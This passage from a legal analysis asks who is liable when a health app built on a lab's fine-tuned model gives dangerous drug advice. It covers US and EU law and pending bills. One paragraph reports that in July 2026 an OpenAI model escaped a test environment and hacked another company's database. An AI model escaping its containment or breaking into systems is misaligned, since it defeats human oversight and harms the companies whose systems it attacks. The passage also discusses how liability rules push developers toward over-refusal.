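Garcia also claimed that Google aided and abetted Character Technologies. To win such a claim, the plaintiff must show that someone else committed a wrong, and that the defendant actually knew of it and gave substantial assistance. It is not enough that the defendant should have known. A part maker, by contrast, can be strictly liable for a defect it never noticed.

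Google argued that nobody can aid and abet a product defect, because product liability doesn't depend on knowledge. The judge disagreed, since a company can still know that another company is distributing a defective product. Garcia alleged that Google's researchers had studied the dangers of LaMDA and reported on them internally, and the judge found this could support an inference of actual knowledge.

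The obstacle to the assistance claim was *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a 2023 decision in which the Supreme Court rejected a claim that Twitter had aided the Islamic State by letting it use the platform like everyone else. Judge Conway found that case different because Google offered its services only to sophisticated customers and tailored them to this customer. Goldman warns that the result could have changed once Google presented evidence. For instance, Google might have shown that one of the companies had fixed the problems after 2021, which would have undercut the inference that Google knew of a defect.

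### A lab that only sells API access

Google had an unusually close relationship with Character Technologies, and most labs know far less about most of their customers. In the symptom-assistant case, the lab sells a standard service and may never have spoken to the software firm.

| Question | What Garcia alleged about Google | An ordinary API supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Did it supply a part? | Yes, the original model and other technology | Yes, its model produces every answer, though the lab may call this a service |
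| Was the part itself defective? | The model's human-like manner was dangerous | Perhaps, if the base model approves dangerous combinations of medicines |
| Did it take a substantial part in the integration? | Yes, through tailored cloud services | Usually not, because the customer writes the instructions and builds the app |
| Did it know of the defect? | Yes, from its own researchers | Only if its tests or a complaint had revealed the error |

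An API lab plainly supplies something, so the patient could avoid the kind of dispute there was over whether Google's technology was in the app. How a court would rule on integration is harder to predict. Goldman reads the order as suggesting that any company offering a language model for others to build on could be strictly liable for whatever they build. Labs might then sell only their own finished products. If the test were whether the app could exist without the supplier, Goldman would be right, because a symptom assistant stops working when the lab cuts off access.

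But that can't be the whole test, because Johnson Controls won even though nobody sells a car without seats. The cases better fit a narrower reading, in which the tailoring and the closeness of the relationship mattered most. The commentary to the newer *Restatement (Third)* also treats technical advice alone as too little for liability. On this reading, a lab would risk liability if its engineers chose the software firm's training data or wrote the assistant's hidden instructions. Fine-tuning through the lab's own platform is an intermediate case, since the training runs on the lab's computers but the customer picks the examples.

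The remaining claim is that the base model was defective, and the counterfactual test is decisive here. If the base model approves the two medicines about as often as the finished assistant does, the patient has a strong claim against the lab. If the base model almost never makes the mistake, the lab will say that it supplied a sound part. The California Supreme Court protected makers of sound parts in *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), partly because it doubted that they could insure against unknown hazards in other companies' products. Ramakrishnan thinks this concern is stronger for general-purpose models because customers can adapt them in far more ways than a valve or a pump.

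### Did the software firm's changes break the chain?

Even if the plaintiff shows a duty and a defect, the lab can argue that someone else's conduct came between its model and the injury. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, describe a modern trend in which a third party's misuse cuts off liability only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. They add that judges apply foreseeability flexibly, and that some courts have shielded gun makers from liability even for easily predictable misuse.

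Those examples involve deliberate wrongdoing, while the software firm was at worst careless. Ramakrishnan discusses a close parallel in which a lab gives a university its newest model's weights, the university carelessly fine-tunes the model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient receives a wrong diagnosis. Ramakrishnan finds it hard to believe that any court would hold the lab strictly liable if the lab had no reason to suspect that the university would be careless.

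The exception in that example may be the patient's best argument. Researchers have known since at least 2023, when Qi and colleagues published their experiments, that harmless-looking fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. A lab that sells fine-tuning to a 30-person health company can hardly call this effect unforeseeable. If the lab gave no warning and offered no way to check the result, a jury could find it negligent even if the software firm was also at fault.

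A strict liability claim would also be difficult, because Section 402A covers only products that reach the user without substantial change, and fine-tuning looks like a substantial change. The patient could argue that the lab sold the model for customers to change, but I know of no ruling that settles how this rule applies to AI.

### Negligence or strict liability?

Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with some reforms, as the main basis for claims against AI developers, partly because it covers harm that product liability misses. Product liability requires a sale or a similar commercial distribution, which excludes harm from stolen weights, from models that a lab uses only internally, and from many free releases.

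The other reason is that a model can have benefits the lab isn't paid for. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses an answer to harm themselves, it will train the model to refuse far too often, and many people will lose useful information. If it pays only when its decision was unreasonable, its interests will be closer to the public's.

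Gabriel Weil, a law professor whose argument Ramakrishnan sets out and answers, favours strict liability because negligence can be too hard to prove. Even if the patient shows that the lab carelessly skipped a test on drug interactions, the patient must also show that the test would have caught the error and that the lab would then have fixed it or held the model back. This may be impossible to prove because models are so opaque. Weil would deal separately with the benefits that labs aren't paid for, by subsidising useful kinds of AI.

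Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would leave the lab just as eager to block any single answer that might lead to a lawsuit. American courts already relax the rules on proving causation when carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a case about a prescription drug overdose, a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it.

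Ramakrishnan also proposes a reform that would help patients further by letting a jury infer the developer's carelessness from an obvious malfunction alone, without expert evidence about testing. Ramakrishnan contrasts a health chatbot that invents plainly false information with one that offers a plausible but mistaken diagnosis. Approving two medicines that every pharmacist knows are dangerous together looks like an obvious malfunction, while missing a rare interaction looks more like the mistaken diagnosis.

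Ramakrishnan has the stronger argument about over-cautious models, but the reform helps this patient less than it first appears to, because it makes carelessness easier to prove without showing who was careless. Strict liability has the same limitation, because the patient would still have to trace the defect to the lab's model.

### The suits now under way

No court is known to have ruled on whether a lab is liable for harm caused by its model inside an unrelated company's app. Ramakrishnan lists a dozen injury suits against Character Technologies, OpenAI and xAI, all over chatbots that those companies offered directly to the public. Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

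The nearest parallel to the symptom assistant is a Florida pastor's suit against OpenAI in a California state court. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, the pastor alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice caused a delay in seeking care that ended in a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs. A ruling could show how courts treat a chatbot's medical mistakes, but it would not settle how to divide responsibility between a lab and a fine-tuner, because OpenAI both trained the model and ran the product.

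### What lawmakers have changed or proposed

California's AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, bars defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the AI, so it would cover the lab, the software firm and the clinics. They can still argue that they were careful or that another company was to blame.

The federal AI LEAD Act would class AI systems as products and let people bring product liability claims under federal law, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. A lab could then no longer argue that its AI system is a service rather than a product, though it might still argue that a bare model behind an API is not a complete AI system.

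Several newer proposals followed an incident in July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked another company's database. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. On 1 October, Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that they had introduced a bill to do this, while Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described the bill as still to come.

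Other senators were negotiating a duty of care for AI developers in September. Their draft would let the commerce secretary ask a company to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). It would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, a separate discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

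| Measure | Status | Who would be liable | Use to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | In force | Creates no new liability; binds developers, modifiers and users of AI | Removes the excuse that the AI acted on its own |
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in 2025, not enacted | AI developers | Opens a federal product liability claim |
| Hawley–Murphy proposal | Announced by 1 October 2026, not enacted | Developers and operators of AI agents | None, because it concerns hacking |
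| Duty-of-care draft | Under negotiation in September 2026 | AI developers, who would answer to the commerce secretary | Indirect |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in December 2026 | Developers | Uncertain, because the patient used the assistant and may not count as a third party |

The duty-of-care draft could help the patient indirectly because, as van der Merwe and colleagues explain, courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence. But it could also hurt the patient's case, because an override of state AI laws might remove AB 316. Whether the override would affect ordinary negligence claims depends on its final wording. Any of these federal bills that Congress has not passed when its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

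## What does the EU's new product liability law give a harmed person?

In the EU, the patient will not have to prove that anyone was careless. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes companies liable for injuries that their defective products cause. It treats software as a product, whether it runs on the patient's phone or in the cloud, and AI providers as manufacturers. American courts are still divided on whether software is a product. Under the directive, the software firm is liable for the whole assistant, including the lab's model inside it, so the patient has to trace the error only if suing the lab.

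### When and where it applies

The directive covers products that first reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. The original text said after 9 December, and the old 1985 product liability directive would continue to cover only products marketed before that day, so neither law covered products launched on 9 December. A correction in May 2026 fixed this.

EU states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will miss the deadline. In September, Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, others including France and Ireland had not published one, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. According to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), Germany then passed its act and published it on 27 October. Austria finished consulting on a draft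 on 12 November, but by 4 December its government had not sent a bill to parliament.

If a member state is late in transposing the directive, a patient there can't invoke it against a private company. The patient would sue under the old national law, which the judge must interpret in line with the directive as far as the wording allows. The judge might well interpret an old definition of "product" to include software, but probably couldn't add a disclosure procedure that the national law lacks. If the delay costs the patient money, the state may owe compensation, but the patient would have to bring a second lawsuit to get it.

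States that transpose the directive may make its rules stricter or milder only where it lets them. Some seem to have done so elsewhere anyway. The directive eases the burden of proof for claimants who face "excessive difficulties", and Finland and Sweden dropped the word "excessive" from their drafts. The risk that claimants will shop around for the friendliest courts looks smaller than Lanphear and colleagues, who write for defence lawyers, suggest. Under EU rules on cross-border claims, the law of the country where the injured person lives usually applies if the product was on sale there, and that law also governs presumptions, whichever court hears the case.

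### Is bad advice a defective product?

The companies' best chance of ending the case early is probably to argue that the harm came from information. The directive's preamble, which guides courts but doesn't bind them, says that information is not a product and that liability does not extend to the content of media files or e-books. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view in 2021, in a case about a health column in the Austrian newspaper *Krone*. The column told readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, because the advice was unrelated to the paper as a physical object.

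Bertuzzi (2024), in *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU*, writes that AI companies might use this ruling, but points out that it concerned a finished product rather than a component, and a much simpler one. A bigger difference is that the symptom assistant exists to answer health questions and its design and training determine the answers, so when it gives a dangerous answer, the software has failed at its only job. Under the law's preamble, people can also legitimately expect software to be designed to prevent hazardous behaviour. The patient has the better argument, but no court has yet ruled on it.

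### Whom the patient can claim from

Suppose the assistant goes on sale in early 2027, built on a model that the lab releases at about the same time. The software firm developed the assistant and sells it under its own brand, and either fact would make it the manufacturer. A manufacturer is also liable for a defective component that it integrated or agreed to have integrated. The firm therefore cannot defend itself by blaming the lab for the error.

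The lab may also be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component. The patient has to show that the model was defective and that it made the assistant defective. The directive leaves little room for an API lab to argue that its model is a service, or that it supplied no part, as Google argued in the Garcia case. A digital service counts as a component if it is built into a product that would lose a function without it. A symptom assistant stops working when the lab cuts off access, so the API fits this definition. Unlike the American component-part doctrine, the directive does not separately cover a lab whose model is sound but whose engineers helped with a bad integration. A claim over that would have to rely on national law.

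Most frontier labs are outside the EU, so the patient might have to enforce a judgment against one abroad, for example in California. The directive also makes the EU importer of a foreign manufacturer's product or component liable, along with any authorised representative the manufacturer has in the EU. The AI Act requires foreign makers of general-purpose models to appoint an authorised representative, with an exception for some open-source models, and the directive's definition seems wide enough to include that representative. The representative may not know that it could owe a patient 600,000 euros. Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, suggests that European industry may have let the law pass almost unopposed because the goods it targets now come largely from abroad.

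The clinics would count as a manufacturer if they had put their own name on the assistant, but they only offered it to patients. In Januschewsky's view, a business that merely uses AI in its own work does not become a manufacturer. Any claim against the clinics would therefore fall mainly under national fault law, so the patient would have to prove that they were careless, for example by telling patients that they needn't ask a pharmacist. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, expect courts to look to the AI Act when they decide how much care was due. The clinics' carelessness would not reduce what the software firm owes, because the directive does not let a third party's conduct lower a manufacturer's liability to the injured person, although the injured person's own carelessness can lower it.

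The clinics may also have to name their supplier, if they count as distributors. A distributor is anyone else in the supply chain who supplies the product commercially, even for free. If the patient can't identify a liable company in the EU, they can ask the distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. A distributor that doesn't answer within a month becomes liable itself. The clinics might reply that they provide medical care and don't distribute software, but they can easily avoid this liability by naming the software firm. The rule won't help the patient identify the lab, because naming one liable company is enough. A data access request is more useful for that.

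### Who controls a fine-tuned model?

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside its manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. This rule adds little to the software firm's liability in the symptom-assistant case, since the firm already made the assistant. It matters more for a company that only fine-tunes models and sells them to app makers. It also matters to the lab, which would like to argue that the modified model is no longer its product.

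The directive takes the test for a substantial modification from product safety law where that law has one. Otherwise, the modification must meet two conditions:

- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or raises the level of risk.

Hacker and Holweg would use the AI Act's concept, so that whoever becomes the new provider under that Act also becomes the new manufacturer under the directive. They combine two indicators. The first is a threshold from the EU's AI Office, under which a modification counts if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. A firm of 30 people would use far less than that. The second is whether the modification adds or increases a risk, whatever computing power it took.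 They count fine-tuning with human feedback as generally substantial. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) summarises their view that system prompts, added reference documents and minor fine-tuning are insubstantial. In the invented test results, the base model alone gave the dangerous answer 1% of the time, the fine-tuned model alone 9% and the full app 10%. The fine-tuning clearly increased the risk, so on this view the firm's modification would be substantial.

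The directive's own test is less certain to give that result, because a lab that advertises fine-tuning for health companies has surely foreseen such a modification. If so, the modification is not substantial, and the fine-tuner does not become a new manufacturer by this route. The test would give labs a reason to leave likely uses out of their risk assessments, though an assessment that ignored them would look bad in a negligence claim.

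Under this rule, a fine-tuner that substantially modifies the model becomes a new manufacturer only if the modification happened outside the lab's control. A manufacturer has control if it carries out or consents to the modification, or if it can still supply updates. Suppose the software firm uploaded its medical conversations to the lab's fine-tuning service. The lab's computers did the training, and they now store and run the fine-tuned model. By selling this service, the lab consented to the modification, and it can still change or withdraw the fine-tuned model. On the plain words of the directive, the modification stayed within the lab's control.

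The lab could point to a limit in the preamble, which says that a manufacturer doesn't consent to the integration of another company's component merely by making it technically possible. That limit seems a poor fit for a service that the lab runs and charges for. The lab might also have banned medical uses in its terms. This might show that it did not consent, but it could still update the model. Wagner's reading of the directive as a whole also favours the patient, since he takes its basic principle to be that liability follows control over the risk.

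Control is harder to determine for open weights, because the firm downloads the model and trains it on its own computers, where the lab can't reach the copy. Read literally, the law might treat a licence that permits modification as consent to every modification, which would give the lab legal control over thousands of models it has never seen. A court would probably avoid that result. The law's reference to updates gives it a reason to, because a lab that publishes a newer version can't make anyone install it.

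The directive is also hard to apply to systems that keep learning after release. It treats a substantial modification through continuous learning as a new release at the moment it happens, but the modification may not happen at any particular moment. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls the same mismatch in the related product safety rules the deepest structural tension in the current framework.

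### When is a model that is usually right defective?

A product must be as safe as the public at large is entitled to expect, so it makes no difference how much this patient trusted the assistant. Courts consider all the circumstances, including how the company presents the product, its foreseeable uses, its ability to learn after release and the needs of its intended users. Warnings count as part of the presentation, but according to the preamble they can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a line at the bottom of the screen about consulting a doctor would not free the software firm from liability for a defective assistant.

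This standard is hard to apply to a model that gives the right answer 90 or 99 times out of 100. When a glass bottle explodes, a court can examine that bottle and ignore the millions that were sound. A language model has no faulty copy to examine, because the same weights produced both the dangerous answer and the safe ones.

A court could treat the dangerous answer itself as the failure. The preamble supports this view by saying that a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for behaviour that causes harm, and by giving an exploding bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. Even a very low error rate would then be no defence. The software firm would be liable even for a mistake that a careful pharmacist could make, whereas the pharmacist would be liable only for carelessness.

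The court could instead judge the system as a whole and ask whether its rate of dangerous answers is acceptable. That would fit Wagner's observation that the idea of a defect has always included much of what courts consider in negligence cases. The court would then need something to compare the rate with. In the United States, a feasible, less risky design is itself evidence of a defect, as *Operational Agency* (2026) explains. The directive is more cautious. A court may take the existence of a better product into account, but that alone does not make a product defective. Software that checks prescriptions against lists of dangerous drug combinations has existed for decades, and the public can reasonably expect a health app to do no worse.

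The kind of mistake matters as well as the rate. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) makes this point about American consumer-expectations tests and criticizes developers for measuring how often a model fails much more than how it fails. Two assistants may both be wrong 1% of the time, but the public would not regard them as equally safe if one errs by sending people to a pharmacist unnecessarily and the other by approving poisonous drug combinations.

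The symptom assistant is probably defective whether each dangerous answer counts as a failure or only the failure rate matters. If 1,000 patients a year ask about these two medicines, a 10% failure rate means 100 dangerous answers, and a simple check against a list would prevent most of them. The lab's base model, with its 1% failure rate, is a closer case. It is defective if each dangerous answer counts as a failure, but if only the rate matters, the lab will argue that nobody expects a general-purpose model to be as reliable as a medical device, and much will depend on whether it has advertised the model for health questions.

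A finding that one version of a model is defective would help other patients. In a 2015 case about pacemakers, the Court of Justice held that if a group of products has a potential defect, a court can treat every product in the group as defective without examining each one. The new law's preamble contains much the same rule for products in the same series. This rule suits AI models particularly well because everyone who uses the same version uses the same weights.

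### Getting the evidence and proving the claim

The patient still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If a patient who sues presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it must be able to protect trade secrets such as system prompts. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand. According to the preamble, defendants should compile new documents for this if necessary. This is a considerable change in countries where claimants have had little access to defendants' files.

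The directive's disclosure rule is still narrower than American discovery. It covers only defendants, so the patient has to sue the lab to get its files, unless national law offers another way. In many EU countries the losing side pays much of the winner's costs, so suing a lab just to see its logs is financially risky. The rule also refers to evidence "at the defendant's disposal" and doesn't mention testing. If the patient's expert wants to send the patient's question to the old model a thousand times, the patient would have to persuade the court that this counts as disclosure, or ask for a court-appointed expert under national rules.

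The directive also has five presumptions. If the patient proves one fact, the court must assume another until the company disproves it.

| What the patient shows | What the court presumes | In the symptom-assistant case |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose evidence as required | The defect | The software firm refuses to hand over its logs |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The defect | The assistant is a medical device and lacks the certificate it needs |
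| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | The defect | The assistant approves a combination that every pharmacist knows is dangerous |
| The product is defective, and such defects typically cause such damage | The causal link | The two medicines are known to cause kidney failure together |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | Proof would require the patient to explain how the model works inside |

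The presumption about disclosure is weaker if the firm deleted its logs on schedule before it heard of the injury, because the firm can then say it has nothing to disclose. The early preservation letter is therefore as important in Europe as in the United States. The safety rule presumption should eventually help because, according to the preamble, it covers products that lack the logging functions the law requires. But the AI Act's logging rules do not apply yet, and until they do, the rules on medical devices are the most promising for this patient.

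The malfunction presumption resembles the reform that Ramakrishnan proposed for American negligence law, except that the court presumes a defect and liability does not require carelessness.

The presumption for difficult cases may matter most for AI. The preamble mentions machine learning as a source of complexity, and says that a claimant need not explain an AI system's specific characteristics to show that proof is too difficult. Once the patient has shown that difficulty, they only have to show that the defect or the causal link is likely, which can decide a case in a country with a high standard of proof. Suppose that tests trace 80% of the assistant's wrong answers to the lab's base model. That would probably satisfy an American civil court. German courts ordinarily require enough certainty to silence reasonable doubt, so 80% might fall short without the presumption but should be enough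 with it.

To succeed against the lab, the patient must also show that the model's defect made the assistant defective. The presumptions mention only defects and their link to the damage, so courts will have to decide whether they also cover this step. Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor whom Bertuzzi interviewed, called the rule on difficult cases a "loose cannon" because nobody can predict how national courts will use it.

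### What the lab can say in its defence

The lab has three main defences, and it has to prove each of them.

The lab has a defence if it can show that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the model on the market. In this case it would run its original model on the patient's question to show that the error appeared only after the fine-tuning. But the directive removes this defence when the defect comes from software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification still within the manufacturer's control. A lab that fine-tuned the model on its own computers and still runs it could therefore lose the defence, while a lab that published the weights would probably keep it. Bertuzzi reports that the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform has objected to this idea of control because software keeps developing and its features depend on how people use it.

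The lab can also show that the error comes from the assistant's design or from instructions the software firm gave the lab, which is probably its best defence. If the firm's app failed to pass on the patient's kidney history, the lab should win on this point. The firm's training examples might count as instructions too, since the lab trained the model on them. The patient would reply by citing experiments by Qi and colleagues, in which harmless examples weakened a model's safeguards. If the firm sent polite conversations about appointments and the model lost its caution about medicines, the error comes from the lab's training process rather than the firm's instructions.

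The remaining defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. This is judged by the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a lab can't rely on its own ignorance. The danger of the two medicines was already known, and anyone could have found the error by asking the model about them. The defence would be stronger for a kind of failure that researchers had never seen. Even then, if the lab keeps control of the model, the defence lasts only until the defect becomes discoverable. A lab might have used it in 2024 for the broad misbehaviour that Betley and colleagues found after narrow fine-tuning, but a lab still running such a model after they published their results in 2025 could not.

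States may exclude this defence in some circumstances. According to Lanphear and colleagues, Finland will continue to exclude it, and Hungary limits it for medicines.

### How long the patient has

The patient has three years to sue, starting only when the patient knows, or should reasonably know, about the damage, the defect and the identity of the liable company. Each company can therefore have its own deadline. A patient who learns of the software firm's role in April 2027 and the lab's in June 2028 would have until April 2030 to sue the firm and until June 2031 to sue the lab. This is much more favourable to patients than American law, under which the time limit can expire for a defendant the claimant never identified. But the lab can argue that a simple data access request would have revealed its name in 2027, so delaying the request is risky.

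The right to compensation expires ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification to the product starts a new period. Labs replace their models so often that the ten-year limit will seldom matter, and an old claim is likely to fail long before then because logs are missing.

### What the directive leaves out

The directive's list of harms leaves out discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial loss. The directive does cover all the financial consequences of a bodily injury, so the patient can claim the full 600,000 euros. States may no longer cap a manufacturer's total liability. An insurer that has paid the medical bills can take over that part of the claim. This could matter a good deal, because a health insurer has lawyers and may have seen the same injury in other patients.

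The directive does not cover financial losses, and this matters most for AI agents because their typical mistakes are bad purchases and wrong payments. For example, ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that the directive would not change JPMorgan's practice of leaving customers to bear losses caused by an AI agent. Those customers would have to rely on their contracts or on national law.

National law can be stricter than it sounds. In 2013, for example, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable for defamatory suggestions from its search box once it knew about them. Hacker and Holweg think the same principle now applies to language models.

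The directive also excludes property that a person uses only for work. If the assistant's software destroyed a patient's phone, the patient could claim for it, even if the patient also used it for work. If the software destroyed the clinics' servers, the clinics would have no claim under the directive. The old 500-euro threshold for property damage no longer applies. The rule for data is tighter, because the preamble excludes data that people use even partly for work. Wagner sees no good reason to treat businesses worse than consumers here.

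The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. If the software firm had built its assistant on a model from a group of volunteers, the firm would be liable for the model's defects, not the volunteers. The directive does cover free products if the supply is commercial, and Januschewsky would treat a free tool on a company's own website as commercial. The same probably applies to a lab that publishes weights to attract customers for its paid services. Some open-weight licences restrict what users may do, so models released under them may not count as open-source software under the directive.

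The last gap concerns models already on sale. A model that reached the EU market before 9 December 2026 stays under the 1985 directive, which did not settle whether software is a product. An assistant built on such a model and launched in 2027 would be a new product, so its maker would be liable under the new rules, but the lab that built the model might not be. A substantial modification counts as a new release, so a major update to the old model would bring it under the new law. The gap should close as labs retire their current models, except for open-weight models, which anyone who has downloaded them can keep using for years.

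## What was lost when the EU withdrew the AI Liability Directive?

The product liability directive does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so it is little use to someone who loses a job offer or a firm that loses money. The AI Liability Directive would have helped with such claims. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in September 2022, together with the new product liability rules, and formally withdrew it in October 2025.

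The AI Liability Directive would have made some existing claims easier to prove, but it would not have created any new liability. How much that matters depends on the kind of harm and the country.

### What the proposal would have changed

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) would still have required claimants to prove fault, meaning intent or carelessness, rather than imposing strict liability. National law would have continued to govern what counts as fault, which kinds of damage courts compensate and how much they award. The proposal covered non-contractual claims by any victim, including companies, for any damage that national law recognises.

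Article 3 dealt with evidence about AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. Someone considering a claim would first have asked the company for the evidence. If the company refused, a court could have ordered it to hand the evidence over, provided the person had enough facts to make a claim plausible. Courts could also have ordered companies to preserve evidence. If a defendant disobeyed an order, the court would have presumed a breach of the relevant duty of care unless the defendant proved otherwise.

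Article 3 of the proposed AI Liability Directive went further than the product liability directive, which allows disclosure orders only against a defendant in a lawsuit that has already begun. Under Article 3, a person could have got evidence before suing anyone, and a claimant could have got it from a company outside the lawsuit after trying the defendant first. But the orders could have reached only the provider of the high-risk system, anyone who had taken over the provider's duties, and the deployer. A lab that supplied only the underlying general-purpose model would probably not have been covered.

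Article 4 dealt with causation. A claimant who blames an AI system has to prove that the defendant's carelessness led to the system's output and that the output led to the damage. The link between carelessness and output is usually the harder one for an outsider, since it depends on what happened inside the system. A court would have presumed that link on three conditions:

1. The claimant had proved the fault, or the court had presumed it because the defendant withheld evidence. The fault also had to be a breach of a duty directly intended to prevent this kind of damage.
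2. It was reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the output.
3. The claimant had proved that the output led to the damage.

For example, a company that forgot to register its system with an authority would have broken a rule, but the court would not have presumed a causal link, because a missing registration doesn't make a system's answers worse. Further conditions depended on who the defendant was.

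| Defendant | Fault that could trigger the presumption | Further limit |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Breach of AI Act rules on training data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, or correcting faults | None if the claimant could reasonably get the evidence and expertise to prove the link |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | For example, ignoring the instructions or feeding in irrelevant data | The same |
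| Provider or deployer of any other AI system | Breach of a duty meant to prevent this damage | Only if the court found the link excessively difficult to prove |
| Private person using AI | Breach of such a duty | Only if the person had materially interfered with how the system ran, or had failed to set conditions they were required to set |

In every case the defendant could still have defeated the presumption by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage.

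A passage in the directive's preamble might have narrowed all this sharply. It excluded damage that a person causes after considering an AI system's advice, on the reasoning that a court can trace such damage to the person in the ordinary way. Read literally, it might even have excluded the claim of the patient in the symptom-assistant case, who took the two medicines after reading the assistant's answer.

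In 2020 the European Parliament asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI. The Commission instead proposed to review the question, along with compulsory insurance, five years after the new rules took effect. Most businesses that answered its consultation thought strict liability was disproportionate.

### A job applicant whom a biased tool rejects

Suppose an employer scores applications with an AI tool that marks down career breaks and therefore rejects more women than men. The AI Act classes recruitment tools as high-risk, so under Article 3 of the withdrawn directive, a woman rejected by the tool could have asked the employer and the toolmaker for logs and test results, and gone to court if they refused.

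The applicant would have struggled to reach the plausibility threshold with only a standard rejection email. Cristina Frattone warns in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) that this requirement could have overwhelmed claimants. If the applicant had obtained the records, they might have shown that the toolmaker's training data fell short of the AI Act's standards. The court would then have presumed that the poor data led to her low score, but she would still have had to prove that she was rejected because of the score. The law professor Philipp Hacker (2022) argued that tools meant to rank and reject people should face at most rebuttable presumptions like this one, because some of the harm they do is unavoidable.

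The employer's best defence would have been that a recruiter looked at the score and made the decision. Frattone thinks courts could have overcome this defence by borrowing from the EU Court of Justice's 2023 ruling on Schufa, a German credit-scoring company. The Court treated a credit score as an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it, and a recruiter who follows the tool's ranking is in much the same position as those lenders.

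The applicant already has stronger legal protection against the employer than the proposal offered. Under EU equal-treatment rules, once she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none. The Court of Justice has also held that an employer's liability for sex discrimination in hiring can't depend on fault. But she has no right to the evidence. In 2012 the court ruled on the case of Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer whom a German company had twice declined to interview. It held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whom the employer hired, although a refusal to give any information can count against the employer.

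Data protection law helps a little, since a person subject to an automated decision can demand an explanation of how the system used their data. That explanation need not include the test results for other applicants, which would show the bias. In Germany, a rejected applicant normally has two months to claim, and if she would not have got the job anyway, compensation for the discrimination itself is capped at three months' salary.

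Equal-treatment law helps her much less against the toolmaker, because its employment rules are aimed mainly at employers. A claim against the toolmaker would usually rest on national fault law, and this is where she loses most from the withdrawal. The toolmaker holds the evidence and may have sold the same tool to hundreds of employers, and she could have used both Article 3 and Article 4 of the directive against it.

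### A small firm that loses money through an AI agent

A furniture maker with 12 employees buys a purchasing agent from a software vendor. The agent, which runs on a lab's model, misreads a supplier's catalogue and commits the furniture maker to 80,000 euros' worth of timber it can't use. The furniture maker can't claim under the product liability directive, because it is a company and its loss is purely financial.

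The proposal would have changed nothing between the furniture maker and the vendor, because they have a contract. It could have helped the furniture maker only against someone outside that contract, such as the lab. Even against the lab, Article 3 would not have given the furniture maker any evidence, because an ordinary purchasing agent is not a high-risk system. Article 4 would have applied only if the court found the causal link excessively difficult to prove, and only if the lab had breached a duty meant to protect others from this kind of loss.

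Whether such a duty exists depends on the country. German tort law protects life, health, freedom and property against carelessness, but generally not money alone, so claimants who lost only money could seldom have shown the fault that the presumption required. France's general rule on fault covers financial loss, and since 2006 the country's highest civil court has allowed people to rely on a breach of a contract between others if the breach harmed them. The furniture maker might therefore rely on the lab's breach of its contract with the vendor. French judges can also infer a causal link from strong circumstantial evidence, so even in France the presumption would have added only some certainty.

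### How the proposal ended

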